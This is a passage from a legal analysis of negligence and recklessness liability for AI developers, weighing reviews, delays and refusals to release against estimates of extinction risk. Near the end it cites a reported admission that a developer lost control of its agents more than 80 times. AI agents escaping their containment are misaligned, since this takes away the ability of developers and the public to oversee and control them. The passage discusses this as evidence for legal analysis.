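The Forecasting Research Institute's study gives a rough range to compare with these thresholds. If the risk is spread evenly over an assumed 500 releases, the skeptics' estimate of 0.12% comes to 1 in 417,000 per release, and the concerned group's estimate of 20% comes to 1 in 2,500.

The review is worth its cost in all three columns, even on the skeptics' figure. The delay and the refusal to release are worth their cost in all three only on the concerned group's figure. On the skeptics' figure, they are worth it only in the column that uses the working figure for L and counts only the developer's own costs. A court can therefore find that omitting the review was negligent even if the experts disagree, but the outcome of a case about the release itself can depend on whose figure the court accepts.

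The review fails the test under some assumptions. If L meant recoverable damages of $100 billion, the review would be worthwhile only if the release added a risk above 1 in 500, which is higher than even the concerned group's figure. If the danger was misuse, a rival's unreviewed model could also make the review pointless. But with the skeptics' figure for the risk and Posner's $600 trillion for L, the review would need to remove only about 1.4% of the risk to pass.

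In every column, refusing to release the model has a lower threshold than delaying it, because never releasing removes ten times as much risk and costs less than seven times as much. This result depends on testing being fairly ineffective, so it does not always favor a plaintiff attacking the whole release. If three months of testing removed half of the risk, the delay would be worthwhile at the working figure for L whenever the total risk exceeded 1 in 17 million. To attack the whole release, the plaintiff would then have to show that removing the other half of the risk justified giving up a further $17 billion, which would require a total risk above 1 in 2.9 million.

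The effects of refusal also depend more on events outside the developer's control. Over 20 months, rivals will probably release several models, so refusal may prevent only part of the danger and withhold only part of the benefit. A court would have to predict how large each part is. To assess the review, the court would mainly have to decide whether independent experts would have found something that the developer could fix.

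### When negligence becomes recklessness

In the example, the review would avoid an expected loss 5,000 times its cost. Leaving out such a precaution may seem reckless rather than just careless. *Recklessness in Tort* (2024) explains that recklessness in many cases describes conduct that is worse than negligent but not fully intentional, though it is not a separate category of tort. A finding of recklessness can allow punitive damages and remove some of the defendant's defenses.

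Section 2 of the Third Restatement, as *The Wreckage of Recklessness* (2008) quotes it from a 2005 draft, sets two conditions for recklessness. The person must know of the risk, or know facts that would make it obvious to someone else in the same situation. The precaution must also be so slight a burden, relative to the magnitude of the risk, that failing to take it demonstrates indifference to the risk.

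The Second Restatement instead required a risk substantially greater than one that would make conduct negligent. Henderson and Twerski (2001) discuss an early draft of the new rule in *Intent and Recklessness in Torts*. They consider it an improvement because it is based on how easily the person could have avoided the risk rather than on the risk's absolute size. But they doubt that creating a small risk should count as reckless, even if the person knew it was easy to avoid, and suggest requiring the risk to be "significant".

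With L at $100 quadrillion, a modest change in ΔP could move a developer from careful to reckless. Suppose a court called it reckless to omit a precaution if the expected loss it would avoid was at least ten times its burden. The Restatement gives no such number, but the assumption illustrates the problem. Omitting the three-month delay would be negligent if ΔP was above 3 in 100 million and reckless if it was at least 3 in 10 million. The developer could therefore be careful on the skeptics' estimate and reckless on the concerned group's.

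The result also depends on what "magnitude of the risk" means. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction is enormous if a court multiplies the probability by the loss, but tiny if it looks mainly at the probability. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* objects that, under Section 2, someone could be reckless for creating a small risk that a precaution with a very low burden would have avoided. Such conduct is inefficient but lacks the immorality people usually associate with recklessness, so many courts may reject this part of the definition. The threshold that Henderson and Twerski suggest would protect the developer only if courts, in judging significance, gave little weight to the number of people who might die.

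What the developer knew is a better guide. Henderson and Twerski call recklessness "negligence with an attitude". In their view, the person must know that the risk is serious and easy to reduce, and must be callously indifferent to the people in danger. Juries can usually infer the indifference from the knowledge. Suppose the developer seriously considered the three-month delay but rejected it because it believed a more careless rival would take its customers. The developer may have been wrong, and even negligent, but it was not indifferent. A developer whose executives refused a $20 million review because they feared what it would find would have a much weaker defense.

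A jury might infer recklessness from a company's habits. Justia's *CACI No. 3113. “Recklessness” Explained* cites *Fenimore v. Regents of the University of California* (2016), which concerned understaffing at a facility for elderly and dependent patients. The court said that a jury could see knowing, repeated violations of staffing rules to cut costs as different in kind from simple negligence. A jury might see a developer the same way if it repeatedly skipped the tests in its own safety framework to meet launch dates. A company's framework is not a regulation, so the comparison is imperfect, but the pattern would suggest that the developer knew what it was leaving out.

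Making knowledge so important could give developers one more reason not to look for dangers, as Ramakrishnan warns. Section 2 partly removes this incentive because a person can also be reckless by ignoring facts that would make the risk obvious to others. But a one-in-a-million risk of extinction could probably never be obvious in this sense.

Repeated accidents are much better evidence of recklessness than a single accident. According to *The Wreckage of Recklessness*, many courts consider earlier incidents when deciding whether someone was reckless, and in one Iowa case a single earlier accident was not enough. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times would therefore be strong evidence that it knew its containment was unreliable, but weaker evidence that it knowingly risked human extinction. Earlier incidents can also lead jurors to overestimate how likely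 a later accident was.

Even a finding of recklessness might not make the three-month delay worthwhile for the developer. *The Wreckage of Recklessness* notes that the Supreme Court has suggested limiting punitive damages to about nine times the compensation. If a smaller accident did $50 million of damage, the developer would then owe at most about $500 million in total, a sixth of the cost of the delay. The outside review costs only a twenty-fifth of that sum, so commissioning it would save the developer money if it lowered the chance of such a judgment by more than four percentage points.
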